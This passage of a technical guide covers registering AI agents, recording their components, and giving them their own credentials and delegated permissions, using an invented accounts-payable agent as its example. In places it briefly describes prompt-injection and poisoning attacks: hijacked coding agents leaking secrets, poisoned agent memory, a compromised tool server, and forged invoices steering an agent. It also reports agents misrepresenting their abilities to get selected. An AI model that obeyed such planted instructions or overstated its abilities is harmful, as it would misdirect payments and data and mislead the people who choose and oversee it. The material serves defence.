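It also helps to record how the team found each unregistered agent. If it found the clerk's invoice agent through an expense claim for a model subscription, the team should start checking expense claims and find out why the scans missed the agent.

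## Recording what each agent is made of and who owns it

Once the security team has found the clerk's invoice agent, the team has to record enough for a colleague to deal with the agent while the clerk is on holiday. The usual inventory fields, such as publisher and installation date, describe a finance package fairly well, because two copies of the same version mostly do the same thing. For an agent, those fields are only a start, because two agents with the same model and code may do entirely different work if one has instructions to pay invoices and the other to summarise them.

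### What a software bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts inside one program. The current baseline for SBOMs is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 17 other organisations on 29 July 2026. It has 17 data fields, up from seven in 2021. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers and licence, the components it depends on, a hash (a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file), and the method used to compute the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, with which tool and when.

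When someone discovers a flaw in a software library, a company can search its SBOMs for that library. If the library isn't listed, the company can conclude that it is unaffected only if the list is complete. The guidance has no test for missing components, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out. CISA asks SBOM authors to state which information they don't know and which they are withholding. This practice is worth copying for agents, because vendors often decline to name the exact model behind their products.

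The baseline also applies to AI software, but leaves any extra fields for AI to other documents. It also lets an SBOM omit files that aren't code. An agent's instructions, which largely determine what it does, are usually in such a file.

### What an agent's entry must add

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that ordinary SBOMs miss model weights, the prompts and memory an agent loads at runtime, and the MCP servers that can feed it instructions. The proposed *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) adds the agent's owner and purpose, how it delegates work, and what it logs. One of its aims is to help investigators reconstruct why an agent took an action. The fields below follow from that aim.

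| Field | What to record | Use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Provider, exact version, where it runs | Finding every agent affected by a faulty model |
| System instructions | The standing text given to the model, its author and hash | Telling altered instructions from disobeyed ones |
| Tools and their descriptions | Server, version, permissions, hash of each description | Finding every agent that uses a compromised tool |
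| Memory | What the agent keeps between tasks, and who can write to it | Knowing what to inspect and erase |
| Data sources | Systems the agent reads, and which ones outsiders can write to | Tracing hostile text and estimating what leaked |
| Credentials | The name and location of each, never the secret itself | Knowing what to revoke |
| Right to create sub-agents | Whether it may, how many, and what they inherit | Checking that stopping the agent stops all its work |
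| Accountable owner | A named person and a deputy | Finding someone who can decide to halt payments |
| Purpose | Permitted work and excluded work | Judging whether a permitted action was a proper one |
| Review date | Last review and next review | Deciding how far to trust the other fields |

The Postmark incident shows why the tools field matters. In Chu's account, a compromised MCP server added a hidden recipient to the emails that agents sent, and an attacker received copies for an extended period. A company with a good register could have listed its affected agents in minutes. A mail log could also reveal the extra recipient, so Chu overstates the case in calling such attacks structurally undetectable without a bill of materials for agents. A hash of the tool's description would not reveal the change if the attacker altered only the server's code.

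Memory is harder to record because it changes with use. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that planted false entries in agents' memory through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. A hash taken when the agent first started would not reveal these entries. The register can record where the memory is stored and how to clear it, but the memory's current contents belong in backups and logs.

### The proposed agent bill of materials

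Chu's agent bill of materials, or ABOM, extends the SBOM with fields for the model, the prompts and the tools. Required fields include the model's name and version, a hash of the system instructions and their source, and each tool's name and version. Optional ones include the origin of any fine-tuning data, a hash of the agent's initial memory and the date of a tool's last security review. CycloneDX, one of the two widely used SBOM formats, already has equivalent fields for the names and versions of models and tools, but none for the hash or source of the instructions or for a tool's permissions.

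Customers cannot compute a hash of a closed model because they never receive its weights. Chu proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of its API, much as a website's certificate ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Customers would still have to trust the provider.

The ABOM proposal lists an agent's parts but has no field for its owner, purpose or next review. A company that adopted it alone would know what had failed but not whom to contact. Chu has released a schema and a program that validates entries, but describes the ABOM as a concept, not a ratified standard.

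*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the flat list with a graph that links the agent to its code, model, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and to the goals, context and results of each run. An investigator could use it to trace a bad payment back to the email that triggered it. But much of the graph changes with every run, so it is closer to a log than to a register.

No finished standard yet covers all the fields an agent needs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum SBOM elements for AI systems in May, which supplement the general SBOM elements. SecurityWeek lists seven groups: metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and datasets. None is specifically for agents. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM)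 for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The SBOM formats are being extended to cover more of what makes up an agent. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) standardises version 1.7, which covers services and machine learning models. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, version 2.0 will also record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where it needs human approval, and what observers have seen it do. The announcement scheduled the release for autumn 2026 and anticipated Ecma's approval in December. SPDX, the other main format, has a release candidate for version 3.1. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists new profiles for services and operations and updated ones for AI and datasets, but none for agents.

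OWASP also has a project to describe agents in both formats. *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, marked as a work in progress, includes an example that lists a finance-summary agent as a service with added properties. *AgBOM with SPDX* is still a request for help. For now, a company can reasonably keep its components in CycloneDX 1.7 and the remaining fields in its own register. In July, CIS (2026) published a spreadsheet that applies its controls on asset inventory and ownership to agents and MCP components.

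### AgentHub and the package registries

Developers share code through package registries, which are public catalogues such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package has a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists its version, licence and dependencies. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to agents. An agent's manifest also lists its capabilities, permissions and communication protocols, and its dependencies include models, datasets and services.

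AgentHub also proposes that publishers sign manifests and document how they built each agent. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, already requires a signature on every package. AgentHub stores each manifest under its hash, so a user can check that nobody has altered it. A separate log records when and why a version became active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and nobody can delete earlier entries. The registry does not supply revoked versions.

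The log is partly a response to the left-pad incident, in which the removal of a trivial npm package disrupted thousands of projects. Deleting an entry from a company's register could cause similar disruption if other systems depend on the register, so administrators should instead change the entry's status and warn the people affected.

Agents fit the package model badly in other ways. Two copies of a package with the same hash contain the same code, but two agents with identical manifests may behave differently because of their context, changes in the model behind an API, or even the hardware. Agents can also publish and select other agents, so a bad entry can spread without any person choosing it. A signature proves who published an agent and that the manifest is intact, but provides little information about how the agent will behave.

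Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only how well people could search such a registry. They wrote 24 queries, each with one best answer, for eight agents in four pairs with overlapping skills. A text search put the right agent first for 20 of the 24. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates about their abilities, the average fell to 17.7, although the right agent appeared in the top three slightly more often. Each query also took 101 seconds instead of about half a second. The researchers saw agents misrepresent their capabilities in ways that helped them get selected. The test is small, but it is a good reason not to fill in a register by asking agents what they can do.

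### What practitioners want from an inventory

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts in companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. Almost all the interviewees agreed that the first step had to be an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The reported survey results concern other safeguards. Of the executives, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails the same rating.

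The case for inventories therefore comes from ten interviews. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their one-sentence description of their method does not explain how they chose participants. Their findings are more useful for deciding which fields an inventory should include than for measuring demand for inventories.

The interviewees wanted a short "agent card" for each agent. It would list the agent's owner and developer, the tools and other agents it interacts with, its inputs and outputs, its expected behaviour and its level of autonomy, and would include evidence that it has only the permissions it needs. (This is different from the "Agent Card" that some agents publish to advertise their skills to other agents.) One interviewee in healthcare said a colleague with access to patient records could create an agent and share it, giving the recipient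 access to the records through it. An inventory entry should therefore record who may use the agent as well as whose access it uses.

Elsayed and Jones recommend generating the cards automatically from the platforms that agents run on, so the cards stay current. This works for models, tools and permissions, but not for purpose or ownership, because a platform records who created an agent, not who has agreed to be responsible for it.

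### What counts as one agent

Suppose the company uses one design for its accounts-payable agent in Britain, Germany and France. Each country's deployment handles 400 invoices a day and starts a separate run for each one. Each run creates two sub-agents to read attachments. The company then has one type of agent, three deployments, and 3,600 new running agents every day (1,200 runs and 2,400 sub-agents).

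The deployment is the best unit to register for most purposes, because it has one owner, one set of permissions and one configuration that someone can approve or switch off. A register of types would hide the fact that the German agent can reach a different bank, and a register of running instances would be out of date before anyone could review it. Three entries can share a parts list for the common design, while the logs record each run and the deployment it belongs to.

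CISA's rule of listing instances of a software component separately if their metadata differ also works for copies of agents. A copy needs its own entry if it has a different owner, purpose, model, set of instructions, tool or level of access. Twenty identical copies that split the day's invoices between them can share one entry. Ten clerks' copies of a desktop agent can also share an entry if they have the same settings and equivalent access, provided the entry links to a current list of users. If one clerk connects another MCP server, that clerk's copy needs its own entry.

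Sub-agents are harder to record because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, operators cannot always see them. A sub-agent can share its parent's entry if it ends with the parent's run and has no access that the parent lacks. Otherwise it needs its own entry. Each agent can still have its own identity under this rule, provided the identity of every run and sub-agent can be traced to a registered deployment.

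### An entry for the accounts-payable agent

The British deployment might have the following entry. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | ap-invoices-uk; active since 1 September 2026 |
| Owner | R. Osei, accounts-payable manager; deputy L. Brandt, financial controller |
| Purpose | Match UK supplier invoices to purchase orders, keep supplier contact details current, schedule payment of matching invoices, and draft replies. Not for refunds, payroll or adding suppliers |
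| Users | Six accounts-payable clerks |
| Copies | Up to 20 runs at once; separate entries for Germany and France |
| Model | Example Model 4, version dated 14 August 2026, through the provider's API |
| System instructions | Version 12 in the finance code repository; author R. Osei; hash on file |
| Program | Agent program 3.4; SBOM attached |
| Tools | Mailbox server 2.1: read messages, save drafts. Order server 1.8: read purchase orders. Supplier server 1.3: edit addresses and contacts, not bank details. Payment server 4.0: schedule payments up to £5,000. Hashes of all descriptions on file |
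| Memory | Notes on suppliers, kept for 90 days; only this agent can write them; the service desk can erase them |
| Data sources | Accounts-payable mailbox (anyone can send to it), purchase orders, supplier database |
| Credentials | Four, one for each tool server, in the company vault; none shared with another agent |
| Sub-agents | Up to two per run, to read attachments; no access to other tools; end with the run |
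| Dependent systems | Weekly cash forecast |
| Logs | Finance log store, under the agent's identifier |
| Review | Last on 1 December 2026; next on 1 March 2027, or when a recorded component changes |
| Unknown or withheld | Provider withholds the hash of the model |

Software can fill in most of these fields, but the owner has to write the purpose and confirm the rest. Access to the register also needs to be restricted, because the entry would help an attacker by identifying a mailbox that accepts outside text and a tool that moves money.

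### Making registration a condition of access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare the register with the live agents periodically, and to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it. The comparison can turn up several kinds of mismatch:

- A live agent has no entry, because nobody approved it or because somebody forgot to record it.
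- An entry has no live agent. The agent may have gone out of use, or it may run only at the end of the month.
- The agent and its entry both exist but disagree, for example about the model or the tools.

The system that issues access tokens can enforce the rule by looking up the agent's identifier and refusing a token if it finds no active entry. This gives employees a strong reason to register their agents. But it works only for agents with their own credentials, not for a script that logs in with the clerk's password.

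The rule also means that mistakes in the register can interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a company has 200 live agents and has approved 190 of them, but its register lists only 180 of the approved ones. Enforcing the rule would block the 10 unapproved agents and 10 approved ones. Half of the blocked agents would be legitimate, even though the register covers almost 95% of approved agents. Blocking an agent in the middle of a task can do further damage. If the accounts-payable agent loses access after scheduling a payment but before marking the invoice as paid, a clerk may pay the invoice again.

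The opposite mistake, leaving an entry active after its agent is no longer in use, is harder to notice and lets anyone who holds the old key keep using it. Anyone who can edit the register can now grant access, so changes to it need the same protection as changes to permissions.

The company must also decide what happens when the register is unavailable. Refusing every request would stop all its agents at once, while relying on saved approvals could admit an agent that has just lost its approval. The agencies recommend that systems fail safely and keep some functions when others stop. The accounts-payable agent, for example, might be allowed to keep reading invoices and saving drafts for a short time, but not to schedule payments.

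A sensible way to introduce the rule is to spend a few weeks recording which agents it would have blocked. The team can then correct the register and start enforcing the rule, beginning with systems that move money or hold sensitive data. The team also needs an emergency procedure that lets a named person register an agent for a day or so. Without one, people will lend agents their own passwords when something urgent stops working.

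### Signs that the register is failing

The owner's name is the first part of an agent's record to go out of date. A nightly comparison with the staff list will find owners who have left, but not those who have changed roles or never knew they were owners. A better test is to ask each owner what the agent is for and how to stop it. Someone listed as the owner of 60 agents probably won't be able to answer for all of them.

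The team can find tools missing from the register by comparing each entry with the agent's logs. If the entry lists four tool servers and the logs contain calls to five, someone has changed the agent without updating the register. If the agent has not called a listed tool for months, the team may want to remove the agent's permission to use it.

Copied inventory entries suggest that people are filling in the form only to get access. Typical signs are identical purposes for agents in different departments, or dozens of reviews completed within the same minute. Two entries that share a credential are more serious, because revoking it for one agent also stops the other.

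The team can also check a random sample by hand, although a small one proves little. If one entry in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time. The sample should come from the live agents found by searching, because a sample drawn from the register would miss any unregistered agents.

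## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

A company can block an unregistered agent only if its systems can tell the agent apart from the employee who set it up, which depends on the credential the agent presents. The usual credentials were designed for people or ordinary programs. They differ in what they reveal about the caller and in how much damage someone can do with a stolen copy.

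### Six kinds of credential

| Credential | What it proves | How narrowly it can be limited | How fast it can be withdrawn | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | Someone has the employee's password or open session | Hardly at all: the agent can do whatever the employee can | Within minutes, but the employee loses access too | Whether the employee or the agent acted |
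| Shared service account | One of the programs that use the account made the request | To what all those programs need between them | Within minutes, but every program stops | Which program acted, and for whom |
| Static API key | The caller has a copy of the key | Often only to a whole API | At once, if someone notices the leak | Who is calling, and for whom |
| OAuth access token | An authorisation server granted this access | To certain operations at one service, for minutes or hours | Often only when it expires | Whether the caller is the program that received it; usually the task |
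| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | The caller is a program that the company's platform recognises | To one program, for a short time; its permissions come from elsewhere | When it expires, once the platform stops renewing it | The person and the task |
| Token bound to a key (DPoP) | The same as an OAuth token, and that the caller holds the matching key | As for an OAuth token | As for an OAuth token | Usually the task; the contents of the request |

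Anyone who has a copy of a password or an API key can use it. The same is true of most OAuth access tokens, which engineers call bearer tokens for this reason, although a token expires and covers only certain operations. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, can't always revoke one early, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) removes the need for a stored secret. When a program starts, an identity service checks what it is and where it is running, then issues a certificate or signed token that soon expires. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that this proves a trusted program is connected, but not what the program will do next.

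DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) helps prevent the use of copied tokens. The agent's program creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. The program signs each request with the private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature. Malicious software on the same machine might still be able to use the key. The signature also covers only the address of the request, not its contents, such as the amount of a payment.

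A company can combine these methods. The accounts-payable agent could use SPIFFE to prove which program it is, receive an OAuth token for one job, and use DPoP so that a copy of the token won't work elsewhere. If a service accepts only an API key, the company can keep the key in a separate program that makes the call for the agent.

The model should never see any of the agent's credentials. The surrounding program can attach the token after the model has chosen a tool. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an attack in which a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which then leaked the secrets in their environment. Ganesan proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware, with a separate key for each service. The software that runs the agent, not the model, would determine which service a signature is for. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

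### Why weak credentials persist

Each of the five practices that NIST criticises in its August post has an understandable cause:

- Employees lend agents their own passwords because this is the quickest way to give an agent access. The record then can't show who did what, which matters most for payments and health data. With consumers' agents, a business may not even be able to tell the agent from the customer.
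- Developers use long-lived API keys and tokens because these are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. The keys end up in configuration files and logs, and stay valid long after a short-lived agent has finished.
- Administrators grant broad access because permissions build up around job roles, and moving to a newer protocol doesn't narrow them.
- Developers run agents under their own accounts because many like to work locally. The agent then has all the developer's access, and the company has no central record of it.
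- Designers ask a person to approve each step because this seems to keep someone accountable. People who see too many requests click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one.

MCP adds a risk to the last practice because it lets a server request more information from the user during a task. A malicious or careless server could use this feature to request a password. The MCP specification warns against using it for sensitive information.

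Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% used shared API keys for them. Most of the reasons above have to do with convenience rather than ignorance, so more guidance will probably change little. A commenter on the NIST post, who sells an alternative, argued that the safe method has to be the easiest one. For the accounts-payable team, that could mean a service that gives any registered agent its own credential within minutes, so nobody has to borrow the clerk's.

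### How an agent acts on a person's behalf

When the agent uses the clerk's login, it impersonates the clerk, and the payment server cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, argues for replacing impersonation with delegation, in which the agent shows that it has the clerk's authority while remaining identifiable as a separate party.

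Suppose that on the morning of 4 December a clerk, J. Marsh, asks the agent to process the day's invoices.

1. Marsh logs in and consents. The consent can be a screen that lists the access the agent wants, or an administrator may have approved the agent for all six clerks in advance. The agent receives a token that represents Marsh's approval.
2. The agent proves its own identity, for example with a SPIFFE credential.
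3. The agent sends both credentials to the authorisation server and names the service and permissions it needs next. This is OAuth token exchange. Marsh's token is the subject token, for the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent's credential is the actor token.
4. The authorisation server checks both, looks up the agent in the register, and issues a new token for that one service. The token identifies Marsh as the subject and the agent as the actor.
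5. The service checks the token's signature, expiry time, permissions and intended recipient. It then carries out the request and logs both names.

The new token should allow only actions that the task needs and that both Marsh and the agent are allowed to take. The agent may schedule payments of up to £5,000, but if Marsh is a junior clerk with a limit of £2,000, the agent can schedule no more than £2,000 when it works for Marsh. The token exchange standard leaves the authorisation server to work out these combined permissions, so the company has to configure the server to do so.

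SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that sells digital credentials, objects to requiring a person to approve a new OAuth connection for each interaction. It proposes giving the agent a permanent identity, with permissions that last for one task or session. The two approaches are compatible, since the agent in this example keeps its identity from day to day and gets new tokens for each batch.

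No clerk is present during overnight runs, so the token should identify only the agent, and the register should identify the accountable owner. If Marsh's token stayed valid until morning, the log would wrongly record that Marsh had requested the overnight work. Agents that serve several people at once are harder still. South found no popular protocol that supports them when those people have different permissions. The company can avoid this problem by starting a separate run for each clerk.

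### One token, from the clerk to a sub-agent

One of the day's messages has an attachment, and the agent starts a sub-agent to read it. The authorisation server performs a second exchange, with the agent's token as the subject token and the sub-agent's credential as the actor token. If the agent handed over its own token instead, the sub-agent could save drafts and read the whole mailbox. The details below are invented.

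| Field | Token from the clerk | Agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | J. Marsh | J. Marsh | J. Marsh |
| Acting program | ap-invoices-uk | ap-invoices-uk, run 118 | Attachment reader 1, started by run 118 |
| Valid at | Authorisation server | Mailbox server | Mailbox server |
| Permissions | Process invoices | Read messages, save drafts | Read invoices |
| Task | Invoices of 4 December | Invoices of 4 December | Message 17 of that batch |
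| Lifetime | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

Narrowing the sub-agent's authority limits what it can do directly, but it can still mislead the agent. Suppose the attachment contains a false notice of new bank details, and the sub-agent treats it as a command. The supplier server will reject the sub-agent's token, which is valid only at the mailbox server, and the sub-agent can't save a misleading draft. But it can still return a false summary to the agent, which can get a token for the payment server.

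The mailbox server also has to support the narrow permission. Many mail systems offer one scope for reading all mail. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a program request narrower access, such as to the attachments of one message, but this helps only if the mailbox server supports the request and enforces it.

Token exchange does not guarantee that authority shrinks, so the authorisation server has to refuse any request for more than the previous token allowed. Ganesan's design makes this a fixed rule by requiring that a sub-agent's authority be a subset of its parent's in services, actions and duration, and that its keys be at least as well protected as the parent's.

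A sub-agent with its own identity may also be indistinguishable from its parent in practice. SPIFFE identifies running programs, and many agent frameworks run the sub-agent inside the same program as its parent. The identity service then detects only one program, and nothing outside that program can prove which agent used a token. A company that wants to enforce separate identities has to run the sub-agent as a separate process or container.

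### When a hop drops the person or the task

A request can lose information each time authority is transferred. Suppose the payment server replaces the incoming token with its own service account when it calls the bank's system. This common shortcut removes Marsh from the request, so the bank's system can check only the service account's limit. A mistake in the payment server could then let the agent schedule a £5,000 payment for a clerk whose limit is £2,000, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

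Other controls also fail when six clerks share an agent that makes requests under its own name. Many companies forbid the same person to edit a supplier's record and pay that supplier. If both requests arrive under the agent's name, no system can check whether they came from one clerk or two. If the company suspends Marsh during an investigation, the bank's system can't find and stop the payments that resulted from Marsh's requests. An investigator can trace those requests to the agent in the log, but not to one of the six clerks.

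A different problem arises when the token omits the task. Suppose the agent's token for the order server identifies Marsh and the agent and permits reading purchase orders, but doesn't identify the batch. Instructions in a malicious invoice cause the agent to look up the prices agreed with a rival supplier and put them in a draft reply. Marsh and the agent are both allowed to read those orders, so the order server has no basis for rejecting the request. If the token identified the batch, the server could at least reject requests for orders unrelated to the day's invoices, although someone would have to write that rule. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry this kind of context from one call to the next.

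A token can list the complete chain of earlier programs that passed on the authority, but under the token exchange standard that history is only for information. A service bases its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, so the payment server would not refuse a request just because an untrusted sub-agent appeared earlier in the chain.

### Adopted standards and drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, publishes finished specifications as RFCs. Its drafts may still change or lapse. Much of what a single company needs has been adopted, but several specifications for longer chains have not.

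| Specification | Status | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, with extensions for token exchange, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests | Published RFCs | Access, delegation, protection of copied tokens, detailed permissions |
| OpenID Connect | Adopted OpenID standard | Logging in the person for whom the agent acts |
| SPIFFE | Established open standard | Identifying the running agent |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft | A stricter edition of OAuth, already required by MCP for authorisation |
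| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF draft, May 2026 version | Letting a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach |
| OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining | IETF draft, June 2026 version | Carrying identity from one organisation to another |
| Transaction Tokens | In development | Carrying the person and context along a chain of calls |

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a method that would spare Marsh a consent screen for every tool. The agent presents proof of Marsh's login to the company's login system. If company policy allows the connection, the agent gets a signed grant, which it exchanges for an access token at the application it is connecting to. The method is still a draft, but login vendors have already adopted it for agents, according to Ganesan. *OAuth Identity and Authorization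 Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes repeating the same procedure at each boundary when a call crosses several organisations.

The IETF also has a draft specifically about agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and workload identity to agents, without defining a new protocol. Its authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the text, and by September it had replaced the original version with its own draft.

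Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. They also argue that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles, because agents are easy to copy and don't behave consistently. Their objection is strongest where a chain crosses companies that don't trust each other's authorisation servers. Marsh's example stays within one company and uses one server, and South judges that existing OAuth works well in that setting if the person is present. Agents' unpredictable behaviour is a problem, but giving an employee a credential doesn't guarantee good conduct either.

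### Authorisation in MCP

MCP did not require authentication when it launched in November 2024, and four revisions have since added to its rules. The current text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dates from 28 July and still makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that support it should follow the OAuth-based procedure, while servers on the user's own machine should take credentials from their environment. In practice, that often means an API key in a configuration file, a practice NIST criticises.

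For a remote MCP server, the agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. The server must also not pass the agent's token on to another service. If the mailbox server needs to call the company's mail provider, it has to get a separate token. These rules stop a malicious server from reusing the agent's token elsewhere, but the mailbox server must also include Marsh's identity in the new token, or the chain linking the request to Marsh is broken. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this second step and that developers often wrote their own version.

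Under the July text, an agent's software that is working for a user should request a wider token if a server refuses a call because the current token's scope is too narrow. This suits an agent whose needs become clear only as it works, but a narrow first token gives little protection if Marsh approves every later request or the authorisation server does so automatically.

The way an agent's software identifies itself has also changed. Earlier versions relied on dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with an authorisation server and receive an identifier. The current version keeps this only for compatibility, and the preferred identifier is now a web address from which the server can fetch a description of the program. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision also ties a program's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them.

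### How deployed MCP servers handle credentials

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what servers do in practice, as opposed to what they should do under the specification. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 answered as live servers. They checked 100 by hand and found one mistake.

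| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The exposure in the first row is probably less serious than it looks. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone query more than 5,000 records.

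The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers in full and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, a flaw involved dynamic client registration. In one version of the attack, an attacker registers a program with a return address they control and sends an employee a genuine-looking approval link. If the employee approves, the server sends the login code to the attacker. The 119 servers were not a random sample, because all of them allowed dynamic registration and the researchers had to leave out 316 others because of strict corporate access controls.

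*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger scan. The rate is most likely higher because outsiders can more easily audit servers that don't require a login. Some of the static tokens in that audit were predictable or empty, so they offered little more protection than having no token. Both studies cover only servers visible from the internet, not those inside company networks.

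Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found published servers with working keys for AI models written into the code. Ganesan also cites a count of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. Leaks can also disappear between counts. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported a list of servers with leaked credentials, but its repeat collection found only one expired token.

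### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to other services, chiefly the customer database Salesforce, and Drift kept OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025 a thief used the tokens to copy data from many customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

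CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that the break-in began months earlier, in March, when the intruder gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account. The intruder later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent much of the next few days counting and mapping the records. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Salesloft cut the connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until 23 August.

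The thief searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into the text of support cases. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them.

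Short-lived access tokens give little protection if the refresh token is stored with them. A refresh token is a long-lived credential that a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, and the stolen credentials included refresh tokens. Without them, a ten-minute access token would have expired before the export, which came five days after the first login. But a thief who already knew what to take could still have finished Cloudflare's three-minute export within the ten minutes.

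Binding the tokens to keys would have made copies useless outside Drift, unless the thief could also get the keys, which might have happened if Drift had stored them in the same cloud environment. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, favour zero standing privilege, under which an agent gets access only for the task at hand and holds no credential between tasks. A chat agent that answers customers at any hour would need a new grant for each conversation, which takes more work to build but leaves a thief far less to steal.

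Who revoked a credential also depended on its type. Salesloft could replace the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to cancel the key at that service themselves.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's language model played any part. The thief used the tokens directly, and the same attack would have worked against an ordinary program with the same connections. The case is evidence about the risk of storing credentials. That risk matters for agents because they need many connections, and a vendor that runs agents for hundreds of customers holds tokens for all of them.

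### A valid identity and an unwanted action

An agent can also cause harm with credentials that nobody has stolen. If one of the 4 December invoices is a forgery for £1,800 that quotes a real order number, the agent's request to pay it passes every check. The token identifies Marsh and the agent, it is valid at the payment server, the amount is under Marsh's limit, and the signature matches the key. The log correctly records who acted, but Marsh did not want to pay a forged invoice.

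Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call authentication necessary but insufficient, because knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may take that action for that person and task. Ganesan describes an incident in which a malicious message in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The agent's token was genuine, but it covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

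Ganesan's design would have Marsh approve each high-risk payment with a passkey, a login key kept on a phone or computer. The approval would cover the exact supplier and amount, so nobody could reuse it for another payment. It would be good evidence that Marsh agreed to pay £1,800. But Marsh would see a summary of the same forged invoice, with its real order number, and might well approve it.

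## Deciding what an agent may do

Someone chose the £2,000 limit on what the agent could schedule for Marsh. Permissions are harder to choose for an agent than for a clerk because, according to NIST's concept paper, nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need to take.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job depends on a request in ordinary language. Suppose a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else, but nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the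 issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has also read the issue, which may contain an outsider's instructions. Clearing the agent's context before setting the new permissions is safe, but it discards what the agent has learned.

A company can decide some of an agent's permissions in advance. An accounts-payable agent, for example, will never need access to payroll, whatever the invoices contain. Most recent research concerns permissions that depend on the task.

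### Levels of permission

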